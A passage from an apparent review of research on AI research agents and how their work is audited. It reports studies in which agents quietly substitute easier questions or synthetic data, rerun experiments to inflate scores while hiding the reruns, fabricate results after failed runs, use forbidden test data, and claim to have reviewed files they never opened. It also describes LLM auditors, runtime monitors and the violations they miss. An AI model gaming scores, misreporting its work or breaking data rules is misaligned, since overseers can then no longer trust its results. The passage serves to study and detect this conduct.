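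The narrower definition suits the term "evaluator gaming" because the agents did not exploit a scorer. But the collaborators had a valid point about the research. An underpowered experiment usually produces a negative result whether or not the idea is good, so an agent that must deliver a paper can always run one and report the result. The research question changed from whether anyone can build this detector to whether these attempts failed, which is far easier to answer.

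To check whether the pattern depended on one model or program, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly. It also made no original contribution and reported a negative finding. It did better than the first agent in that it found and used a dataset with a real shift, while the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also registered its hypotheses before testing them. This was a single run on one question.

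The same model disclosed less in a different kind of test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a method from a recent paper that the models had not seen. After correction for slower training and gains outside the task, Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's improvement. Fable's achieved no real improvement.

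Both agents reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their techniques at length while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them.

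Epoch AI had fixed the score in advance, so this is closer to evaluator gaming than to drift. But the omission has the same effect on a reader as drift would. The table appears to show how well the technique performs, when the experiment measured how well its luckiest run performed. Owen and Bye say the behaviour is likely reward hacking but leave open how much of it was deliberate.

Sol may have behaved differently because one task set a score to beat and the other posed an open question. Opus's subagents were also asked to judge a whole paper, so there was less to gain from a lucky run. The two tests differed in many other ways, including the field and the agent software, so this explanation is only a guess. Given these differences, the clean record in the shadow evaluation is weak grounds for trusting an agent working towards a target score.

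### What to ask a reviewer

These results argue against asking a reviewer whether a paper is good. The following questions are aimed at the point where the agents in the shadow evaluation went wrong:

1. Here is the original question. Which parts of it did the experiment test, and which did it leave out?
2. If the main claim were false, would this experiment have come out differently?
3. How did the agent choose its cases and measures, and which would a sceptic have chosen?
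4. Which one objection, if correct, would do the most damage to the main claim?

The first question requires knowing what the researchers asked for. The subagents saw only the PDF, so they could tell that a claim went beyond its evidence but not that the researchers had asked for something else. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives its reviewer more information by writing a new reviewer prompt at the start of each run from the research task and a description of the dataset. Its reviewer comments on novelty, rigour and direction, but no one has tested whether such a prompt helps it notice a substituted question.

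The second question makes the flaw in the trivia test of honesty easy to see, since learning more facts would also raise the score. The planted mismatches in *SoundnessBench* suggest that a model can answer this question when the gap between the concept and its measure is wide. Researchers would have to plant closer substitutes, such as accuracy for honesty or model size for alignment, to find out whether it can also do so when the gap is narrow.

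The third question would have caught the five traits and the six statistics. The AI reviewers raised those objections without being asked, so the harder problem is getting the agent to act on the answer. The fourth question is meant to help by separating the most serious objection from the rest. The agent could then be allowed only to change the design, withdraw the claim or stop. A caveat would count only if the agent also narrowed the abstract and conclusion to match it. None of these studies tested whether an agent given a ranked review and such a rule would change its design or just argue that the objection is minor.

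It also matters what the reviewer has read. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent did not open all of them, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Runs with such a misleading report missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. A supervisor should therefore compare the reviewer's account with the record of files it opened. (Auditors that search an agent's logs for substitutions are a separate method.)

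Before relying on a reviewer, a supervisor can give it a few designs known to be sound and a few with a planted swap, then count how many sound designs it rejects and how many swapped ones it approves. This would reveal a reviewer that approves or rejects everything. It would also show which prompt suits the model, which matters because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 responded so differently to the same strict instructions.

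The timing of a review may matter as much as its wording. The agents in the shadow evaluation received their reviews after they had built their experiments and drafted a paper, when a new design meant discarding days of work. A reviewer could ask the same four questions about a one-page plan, when a bad answer would mean almost no lost work. The persona agent committed to its design after five hours, so its review would have had to come on the first day.

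## Finding substitutions in papers, code and logs

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can object to a weak design but can't tell whether the agent used different data from what the paper names. The evidence for that is in the code and logs, which are long, so most researchers who study this problem use a language model as the auditor and measure how much it finds.

### Four faults in an invented task

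Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that can take a project from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and using test scores to choose which experiment to report.

The models behind these systems may have seen any public dataset during training, so the researchers invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system must build a classifier that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could control the difficulty and knew the best score an honest classifier could get.

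The test of benchmark choice used 20 datasets of varying difficulty with meaningless names, listed in a new random order for each run. Each name appeared with an invented best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. The system had to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs where it made a choice, while random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. Choosing by position is a poor method, but it didn't favour easy datasets, because the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 did favour them when the previous scores were shown, drawing 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. It may have picked them to get good results easily, or it may have taken high scores as a sign of an established benchmark. The test does not separate these explanations.

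To test for leakage, the researchers flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test items. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so with 20% flipped it should score about 80%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

Neither system did this in any of its 20 runs, but six of the 40 runs exceeded the limit because the system had changed the data. The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% three times, which is practically impossible when a fifth or more of the labels are wrong. It had used part of the supplied data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and a synthetic dataset in another, where its score stayed below the limit. The reason recorded in its logs for the synthetic data was faster training or prototyping. Agent Laboratory did not disclose the change in either of its two papers, and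 The AI Scientist v2 left it out of some of its papers.

The undisclosed synthetic datasets are clear cases of silent drift, because the prompt specified the data and included a script to load them, the replacement was easier to use, and a reader of the paper could not have known about the change. Using a subset is milder, since a random sample still tests the same rule, though less precisely. The count of seven altered runs may be too low, because a swap that leaves the score below the limit attracts less attention.

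For the metric test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally defensible scores. Both are versions of accuracy that give more weight to complicated sequences:

weighted accuracy = Σ *Cᵢ* · *correctᵢ* / Σ *Cᵢ*

Here *correctᵢ* is 1 if the classifier gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise. *Cᵢ* is the number of different shapes in the item for one metric and the number of different colours for the other. The researchers could worsen the score on either metric by mislabelling some of the items with the most shapes or the most colours. A system that hides unfavourable results would then report only the metric with the better score.

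Agent Laboratory followed the order of the prompt instead. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where the researchers had made it the worse one. When the colour metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 most often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used something else, such as F1, training loss or a measure of its own. The researchers found no evidence of intentional misuse. For drift, though, these 16 runs matter more than that finding, because a reader who sees an F1 score can't tell from it that the user had asked for a different metric.

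The last test checked whether the systems use test scores to choose which experiment to take forward. The researchers took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would not change its choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment 82.0% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it, and the share of times it chose the bottom-ranked one rose from 0% to 49.0%. Agent Laboratory shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top-ranked experiment and from 1.0% to 10.0% for the bottom-ranked one.

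A winning score chosen this way is partly due to luck, as with the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test. The experiment shows that both systems favor high test scores, but it does not measure how much this inflates the scores in a typical paper.

### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare or absent, they planted it, for example by editing the code to mix test data into the training data and changing the logs to match. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

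In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the paper alone and the figure after it is for all the material. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Fault | Accuracy (%) | Faults caught (%) | False alarms on sound projects (%) | Flags that would be right if 10% of projects had the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5 → 72.5 | 67 → 87 | 52 → 42 | 13 → 19 |
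| Data leakage | 45.5 → 80.0 | 47 → 83 | 56 → 22 | 9 → 30 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0 → 73.5 | 42 → 76 | 44 → 29 | 10 → 23 |
| Selection by test score | 53.5 → 70.0 | 32 → 67 | 25 → 27 | 12 → 22 |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. The logs and code helped a lot, but the false-alarm rates stayed high, and these matter more when faults are less common than in the test. If a share *p* of projects has a fault, and the auditor flags a share *t* of the faulty projects and a share *f* of the sound ones, the chance that a flag is right is

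*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a poorly chosen benchmark. Given all the material, the auditor flags 87 of them, but it also flags 378 of the 900 sound projects, so 19% of its flags are correct. If 1% of projects had the fault instead of 10%, 2% of its flags would be correct.

A clean result is more useful. Of the 535 projects the auditor leaves unflagged, only 13 have the fault, or 2.4% compared with 10% before the audit. The auditor is therefore a reasonable first filter if a person checks the flags. That could be a lot of work, because even a project with none of the four faults can be flagged by any of the four checks. Its chance of getting at least one flag is 77% if the false alarms are independent, and 42% if they overlap completely.

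The comparison may also understate how much an auditor can find from the paper alone. When researchers plant a leak in the code and logs, the paper may contain no trace of it, so an auditor with only the paper can do little but guess. The results also don't separate the benefit of the logs from that of the code.

None of the four faults quite covers the undisclosed switch to other data, which the researchers found by inspecting the runs. That switch is the behaviour in this study that most resembles drift, so the table does not measure how well the auditor would catch it.

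### Comparing the paper with the code

An auditor can also look directly for mismatches between a paper and its code. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports. It adds 543 synthetic ones, most of which GPT-5 created by editing the code of real projects. In one real case, the paper describes multiplying a layer's values by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so the layer can apply fewer transformations than the paper describes. The dataset leaves out ordinary bugs and mismatches that a user can fix by changing a default setting.

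The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the real mismatches between papers and code. Models were best at detecting steps that the paper describes but the code lacks, and worst at detecting important code that the paper never mentions. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that a paper works like a specification, so everything in it should appear in the code, but most lines of code don't belong in the paper. Silent drift can easily involve code the paper omits, for instance when a script drops the difficult examples and the paper doesn't mention filtering.

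These models made the opposite kind of error from the auditor in the four-fault study, missing many mismatches but usually being right about those they reported. In a closer check of 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports were correct, but it found only 51% of the 129 confirmed mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed mismatches the more serious error for verification, because a person can discard a false report but will not look for a problem that nobody has raised.

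The 129 mismatches also offer a rough human comparison, since people did the research, and they amount to more than six per paper. The papers were not typical, because each was in the dataset for having at least one known or planted mismatch, but the count shows that human research has this problem too.

The models' recall may be even lower on papers written by agents. When the researchers supplied only the code, recall on the real cases fell by only about half. Some repositories describe the paper in their documentation, and the models may also have memorized well-known papers during training. Most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, and a paper that an agent has just finished would not be in their training data.

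*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the low recall to the direction of the search. A single model tends to take a claim from the paper and look for it in the code, so it rarely finds code that the paper omits. In the *Dude* system, some agents search in this direction while others start from the code and look for a matching description in the paper. With GPT-5.4, the system found 80.4% of the real mismatches, compared with 58.7% for a single agent. Across four models, the gain was largest for details missing from the paper, averaging 28.5 percentage points.

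Searching from the code also turns up many trivial details, so Liu and colleagues filter out code that has little to do with the paper's contribution. For example, a routine for compressing a model matters in a paper about memory use, but not in one about a new kind of classifier. Without the filters, precision fell from 93.7% to 74.3%. On 20 recent conference papers, the full system reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, while the single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so this check can't measure recall.

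Even an auditor who caught every mismatch between a paper and its code would miss some substitutions, because a paper can accurately describe the wrong experiment. To notice that the question has changed, the auditor needs the original request or an approved plan.

### Made-up results after a failed run

Some of the worst mismatches begin when a program crashes. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten of these tasks, and in eight of them the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data.

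This is the basis for the paper's claim that agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The sample is only ten tasks, which the researchers chose for their suitability. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%. The model is also several generations old.

The logs show that the problem often started with a runtime error or a missing software dependency. The agent filled the gap with simulated results instead of reporting the failure, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate anything. Trehan and Chopra saw a coding agent respond to slow training by simplifying the method. In both cases, the agent worked around the obstacle without asking.

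Human reviewers caught some of these papers from the numbers alone. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored close to 0.5. The AI judge, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases.

The eight cases probably include both fabrication and something closer to silent drift, in which the agent actually ran its method on simulated data but the paper presents the data as real. The count does not separate the two.

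A follow-up analysis comes closer to doing so. It has a category for methods that the paper claims to use but the code does not contain, such as reinforcement learning. This problem appeared in more than half of the ten papers from the researchers' own agent, and in almost all of those from The AI Scientist v2. People checked only the problems that two AI judges had flagged, so they could have missed others.

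Agents that attempt simpler experiments may have fewer failures to cover up. In conference slides about the benchmark, Chen and colleagues describe Claude Code as able to devise novel and complete experiments, but say the results often lack robustness. They describe OpenAI's Codex as reliable at running experiments but poor at designing new ones. The slides include no test of whether this difference affects how often each agent covers up failures.

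### Fourteen types of violation in complete logs

*RIDAR*, by Siow and colleagues, reports the most thorough audit so far, covering the whole trajectory from the first reading of the task to the final report. It defines 14 types of research integrity violation and uses two language models to search for them.

The analyzer, GLM-5.3, reads the log one segment at a time. It keeps a notebook of the task's goal, constraints and results so far, and answers 22 questions about the experiments, plans, claims and sources in each segment. The verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks every issue the analyzer flags against the log and assigns it a type. It then reads the whole log for anything the analyzer missed. The researchers used models from different developers because a model tends to favour its own judgments.

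The notebook records the goal, so this auditor can detect a swap that a comparison of paper and code would miss. One of the 22 questions is whether the agent defined the target or the test so that its method "solves an easier problem than the goal states". The answer is less reliable when the goal is loosely worded.

To check the auditor, 17 researchers marked the violations in 60 trajectories that averaged about 800 steps. The auditor found 83.3% of the marked violations, and 87.1% of its findings matched one of them, for an F1 of 85.2%. F1 fell to 72.5% when the violation type also had to match, partly because the auditor sometimes merged several violations into one finding.

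Most of the recall came from violations that the verifier found when it reread the log. Without them, recall was 38.9%. Using GPT-5.6 Luna as the verifier instead of GPT-5.6 Sol lowered recall by 28.9 percentage points.

Siow and colleagues then ran the auditor on 300 new trajectories and found violations in 299 of them. The average was 13.2 violations per run, with 17.6 for open-ended research and about 6 or 7 for tasks with a fixed score. If the auditor was as precise here as on the expert-marked runs, about 11 or 12 of the 13 would be real violations. But the auditor also counts minor problems, and a citation with the wrong year is enough to put a run among the 299. The 299 result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents change the question.

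The definitions in the appendix allow a closer look. The last column is a judgment based on them.

| Violation type | What the agent does | Does it change what is tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment design gaming | Sets up the test, before any results, to favour a conclusion | Yes |
| Outcome-dependent design change | Changes the test, or the record of it, after seeing results | Yes, unless only the record changes |
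| Evaluator tampering | Alters the supplied scoring code or correct answers without disclosing it | Yes, the metric changes |
| Constraint violation | Breaks a rule about data, method, time or tools | Sometimes |
| Test-case exploitation | Lets test data shape the method | The score no longer measures performance on new data |
| Evaluator gaming | Exploits a weakness in a fixed scorer | No |
| Result fabrication; selective reporting | Reports results that no run produced; leaves out bad ones | No |
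| Scientific reporting manipulation; contribution inflation | Misdescribes work it did; overstates it | No, but either can hide a change |
| Novelty gaming; novelty verification evasion | Presents known ideas as new; claims novelty without a proper search | No |
| Citation fabrication; citation misrepresentation | Gets the source's details wrong; gets its content wrong | No |

The two most common types both concern reporting. Scientific reporting manipulation accounts for 1,541 of the 3,964 findings (39%) and contribution inflation for 741 (19%). In one case of misreporting, an agent combined several image models to classify plant diseases. To test how stable its selection of models was, it repeated the selection on 40 resampled versions of the data. One model appeared in 38 of the 40 selections, and two others in 25 and 22. The agent then added a fourth model without repeating the test,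 but its report described the final combination as validated. The report also stated that the core models appeared in more than 90% of resamples, when only one of them had.

The paper doesn't give separate counts for the types that change the test, but its other figures imply an upper limit. Excluding the two reporting types leaves 1,682 findings across the other twelve. At least 137 of these concern citations, because that many runs had a citation problem, and at least 58 involve test-case exploitation or evaluator gaming. The types marked "yes" in the table therefore account for at most 1,487 findings, which is 38% of the total, or about five per run. The true share is probably much lower, because the 1,487 also include fabricated results, selective reporting, false claims of novelty and any citation errors beyond the first in each run.

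Even exact counts would not give the rate of silent drift, because the verifier labels a change of design by what the agent did during the research, whether or not the report mentions it. An agent that switched metrics after a bad result and explained the switch could get the same label as one that hid it. As with the reproductions by Yu and colleagues, someone would have to check the final reports.

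### Records that an auditor can search

A complete log is only useful if the auditor can find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning at every step in an organised tree, and reports an experiment on whether this helps. The researchers took 50 claims from the final report of each of three systems that had classified variable stars. They altered 25 claims in each set to make the results look better and asked an auditor to find the altered ones.

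An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have given an F1 of 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

Auditors did less well with the records of the other two systems, even though those records contained the evidence. In one case, all three auditors missed that the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. They missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered over separate experiments. This is only one example, but it is the closest to silent drift, since a missing warning, unlike a false number, gives an auditor nothing to look up.

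The records, together with an audit agent, also helped people find errors. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had the agent and the full records found 3.5 on average, while the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups differed in both the records and the AI help, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The group with the agent reported 33 problems, 19 of which did not match a planted error. Those 19 could be false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted.

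In all of these tests, the altered claim contradicted something in the records. An accurate report of an unsuitable experiment would have passed.

### Correcting agents while they work

An audit at the end can come too late to save the work. The DiscoveryAgent team was able to recover after an audit agent discovered that the system had downloaded held-out test data for a protein task despite instructions to avoid it. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, tightened the restrictions and continued from there.

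Siow and colleagues tried to intervene earlier. In the runtime version of their auditor, a single analyzer reads the log as it grows, and a supervising program passes the analyzer's findings to the agent. When the agent tries to finish, the supervisor keeps the session open until the analyzer has reviewed everything. The agent can then correct its work, within limits on time and the number of rounds.

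The researchers repeated 60 of the earlier runs with this monitoring. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4 (36.8%). Monitoring removed 328 violations in total, of which 198 were errors in citations or misdescriptions of the agent's own work. The other eleven types together fell by only 130, or about two per run.

The monitoring therefore seems to have improved the reports more than the experiments. That still helps, because an agent that corrects a false sentence about its data discloses a change that had been silent.

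To find out why violations persisted, Siow and colleagues examined the eight runs that ended with more violations than their unmonitored counterparts. Of the 67 violations left in those runs, the monitor failed to detect 57. It detected another seven, but time ran out before the feedback reached the agent. The agent repaired the last three incompletely. These were the worst runs, so the proportions may differ in other runs.

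The missed violations were often visible only in the complete log, such as a sentence in the final report that conflicts with a result from hundreds of lines earlier. The monitor also had no verifier; adding one would have slowed its feedback. GLM-5.3 did the monitoring and also helped count the violations afterwards, so both figures could omit problems that it tends to miss.

A verifier might fit best at the final check, when the log is complete and the agent can still revise its report. But that is late to catch a change to the experiment's design. The agent would have to repeat the experiment to correct it, and within the time limit it may only be able to disclose the change.

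## Registering experiments first and having another model run them

In preregistration, researchers write down the experiment before they have any results, so reviewers can question the plan early and auditors can later check the work against it. Psychology and medicine have used preregistration for years, so there is evidence on how closely people follow their plans. In some recent work on AI agents, a different model then runs the plan.

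### What a registration fixes

A registration states the hypothesis, the data, the measure, the analysis and the rule for deciding whether the hypothesis passed. Researchers post it publicly with a time stamp before they see the data, and ideally before they collect any. For the invented honesty experiment, the registration might specify that researchers will run 1,000 dialogues per model in which the model benefits from lying, and compare each answer with what the model believes. The rule might be that honesty has improved if the share of truthful answers rises by at least 5 percentage points. If the paper then reports trivia scores, anyone who compares it with the registration will see that the measure changed.

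The comparison can also expose choices that a paper doesn't show, such as collecting data until the result looks good or trying several measures and reporting the best. If a researcher tries *k* independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*, or about 40% for ten measures. Naming a single measure in advance keeps that chance at 5%.

Plans can change for good reasons. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) mentions data that violate the assumptions of the planned analysis, errors in the plan and suggestions from reviewers. Researchers may make such changes as long as they disclose them.

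Registration can't show that the measure was right, so an agent could register the trivia test as a test of honesty and follow its plan perfectly.

### How well people follow their registrations

Human researchers often depart from their registered plans without telling readers. Claesen and colleagues compared 27 studies in the journal Psychological Science with their registrations. Two had no deviations, one disclosed all of them, and the other 24 had at least one that was not fully disclosed. The undisclosed changes most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12). The team could not use another 11 registrations because the final plan was hard to identify or lacked basic details such as the sample size.

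Medical trials have a similar problem. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. Trial reports added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, and declared only 13.7% of all new outcomes. The study counted a declared change as correct reporting, so these figures measure silent changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and 23 were published.

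Many other studies count departures from the registration without checking whether the researchers disclosed them. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools results from 89 articles, nearly all about medicine. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, the main thing a trial measures. But 57 of the 89 articles did not report how many studies had disclosed their discrepancies. A discrepancy can be fairly mild. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 76 of 285 trials had a major discrepancy, and the most common kind was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome.

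The most relevant evidence from human research on operationalization drift is somewhat reassuring. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed deviations, but researchers specified how they would measure their variables more clearly than other parts of the study, and kept to it more consistently. Hypotheses were less stable. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 registrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed a predicted direction. Some registrations contain too little to constrain researchers. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that, of 134 registered sports-science articles that stated a hypothesis, 80 had none in the registration.

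It is also unclear how much registration alone improves results. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 registered studies with 193 unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples, but the two groups did not detectably differ in effect sizes or in how often they found significant results. If registration had stopped researchers from searching for significant results, the registered studies should have had smaller effects and found significant results less often.

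Registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before data collection, may help more. In a comparison cited by *Preregistration in practice*, 44% of their results were positive, compared with 96% in ordinary publications. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* reports that review and detailed templates also make plans more specific, but 14 of the 19 associated articles it checked still had undeclared deviations from the plan.

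### Six models and 415 registered experiments

In most of these human studies, the same people wrote the plan, carried it out and reported the results. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) split these jobs between AI models. Kanke gave six models seven recent language-processing papers and their code. Each model worked once alone and once as a team, and proposed five small experiments per paper each time. One provider refused a set of requests, which left 415 experiments.

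Each registration contained a hypothesis, a method, the controls and one statistic with a threshold. The models could search the literature and read code but had no machine on which to run experiments, so they could not try a test first and register it afterwards. The procedure then had four steps:

1. The proposing agent committed its registrations and estimated the probability that each would pass its threshold.
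2. A separate executor, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, received the paper, its code and one registration. It did not see the forecast or learn which model had proposed the experiment.
3. Kanke deleted the executor's results and reran its evaluation code on a clean machine. Only the rerun determined whether the experiment had passed.
4. Three auditors (the two executor models and Grok 4.7) read the registration, the executor's notes, the files and the output. They listed every departure they found, whether or not the executor had reported it.

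The executor's instructions included "Do not change the experiment to make it easier". If part of a registration was impossible, the executor had to make the smallest change that preserved the question and mention it in the notes.

The executors delivered 412 experiments. Kanke could compare the executor's own result with the rerun for 407 of them, and the two gave the same verdict in 403. The rerun guards against invented results like those in the MLR-Bench runs, where agents filled gaps with placeholder data. But it runs the same code as the executor, so it would repeat a wrong method.

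### What counted as unfaithful

The auditors judged fidelity by whether a departure could have affected the answer.

| Still faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| A choice that the registration leaves open | A different prompt, sample, model or decoding setting that could have changed the result |
| A change needed to run the experiment at all, such as a larger context window | A new rule for failed or excluded cases that affected the result |
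| A departure that plausibly made no difference to the result | A change that the registration forbids, or one that alters the question |

The auditors also judged whether the evidence was valid, meaning that the result came from real data and outputs, without leakage or errors that changed the conclusion. Kanke calls an experiment sound if a majority of auditors judged it faithful and a majority judged it valid, which was true of 369 of the 412 delivered experiments. The paper does not give a separate count for fidelity, so at most 43 experiments, or 10%, failed on fidelity.

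The auditors judged 18% of the experiments run by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those run by GPT-6.1 Sol. If each model ran about half the experiments, that is roughly 37 failures against 6. Some of the gap may come from the experiments themselves, because the models alternated between papers and there were only seven papers. It is also unclear how many of the failures were departures from the plan rather than bugs. Still, a supervisor shouldn't assume that two capable models will follow the same plan equally well.

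The fidelity judgments are less certain than the validity judgments. Kanke measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of auditors scored 0.32, 0.30 and 0.09 for fidelity, and between 0.44 and 0.66 for validity. Low values are partly expected when violations are rare. If two auditors each flag 5% of experiments and share only a fifth of their flags, they agree on 92% of experiments, mostly ones that neither flagged, but kappa is only 0.16 because they rarely flag the same ones.

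Kanke also had another model plant a defect in a copy of each of ten experiments and rewrite the executor's notes to hide it. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single check on experiments from one paper.

The study has two limitations as evidence about drift. The experiments were short, with a median implementation time of 12 minutes, and the proposing agents knew the constraints before they registered, so the executors faced little of the time pressure that preceded the switch away from tree search in Trehan and Chopra's case study. The paper also gives no count of departures that the executors failed to mention, so its results are better evidence of how closely executors followed the registered plans than of whether they disclosed departures.

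### Passing at 5 points and failing at 8

Even when a registered experiment is run faithfully, whether it passes can depend on the threshold the agent chose. For one of the papers, four agents (counting a team as one) registered nearly the same experiment to test whether a language model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Three agents set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their experiments passed. The fourth set it at 8, and its experiment failed. Three AI reviewers later read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

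Whether an experiment passes also depends on the kind of threshold. Suppose an experiment finds a gain of 7 points with a margin of error of 3. It passes if the measured gain must exceed 5, but fails if the bottom of the confidence interval, which is 4, must exceed 5. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used the stricter kind in 122 of their 140 registrations, and 25% of their sound experiments passed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 used it in 5 of 135, and 52% of their sound experiments passed. Ranking the models by pass rate would therefore partly reward lenient thresholds.

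Of the 369 sound experiments, 135 passed and 234 failed. The reviewers considered the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the passes. They found informative evidence in half of the failures, mostly against the hypothesis. A report should therefore give the effect size and its uncertainty as well as the pass-or-fail verdict.

Other experiments ran as registered but could not answer their question. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments were informative, compared with 74% of Sol's. An experiment can be uninformative because the effect it depends on doesn't appear at a small scale or the result is too noisy. The FrozenLake test in the tree-search attempt had a similar flaw, since neither method ever fell into a hole.

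Outside forecasts might identify tests that are too easy to pass. Kanke asked a fresh copy of each model to predict the outcomes from the paper and registrations alone, and its forecasts were not measurably worse than those of the agent that designed the experiments. A supervisor could ask several models for an experiment's chance of passing and question the experiment if their forecasts are close to 100%. Kanke did not test this use, and the forecasts were only moderately accurate.

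### Adding a critic before the plan is fixed

Kanke's teams got criticism before they committed to a design, unlike the agents in the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues. Two copies of a model drafted experiments independently, a third criticised the drafts for validity and feasibility, and a fourth revised or merged them into the final five experiments.

On average, teams produced 2.67 experiments out of five that the judges considered sound, valuable and new, compared with 2.00 for a model working alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so there may be no benefit. The teams' sound experiments also gave informative evidence somewhat more often (64% against 57%). A set of five experiments cost an average of $23.93 for teams and $15.31 for a model working alone.

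The gain was largest for the two smaller models, while Claude Opus 5.5 did as well alone as in a team. Teams also used the stricter kind of threshold more often and gave lower probabilities of passing, which suggests they examined their designs more critically. But each team had a second proposer and a lead as well as a critic, so the comparison can't isolate the critic's contribution and is weak evidence for reviewing a plan before registration.

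### Many programs from one specification

Kanke's evaluation used one program per registration. A different program written from the same text might have given a different result, and rerunning the first one would not reveal this. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much such programs differ. They wrote short specifications for changing a standard classifier for tables of data, such as by filtering out features or stopping training early. They froze each specification and had AI agents implement it repeatedly in separate sessions, making 3,048 attempts in total on 31 tasks.

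In an example chosen as typical, twelve programs that a model judged faithful scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items. The best and worst differed by two items, which could easily be chance. Across the 18 tasks of the main follow-up, the standard deviation between faithful programs was about one percentage point, which is small, but so were the improvements under study.

Ning and colleagues then compared reusing a winning program with implementing its idea again. They picked the idea with the best average over five programs and kept its best program. They tested that program on new data, along with twelve fresh programs written from the same specification. The table gives gains over the original classifier in percentage points.

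| How the agents worked | Winning program | Average fresh program | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a few model calls | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) |
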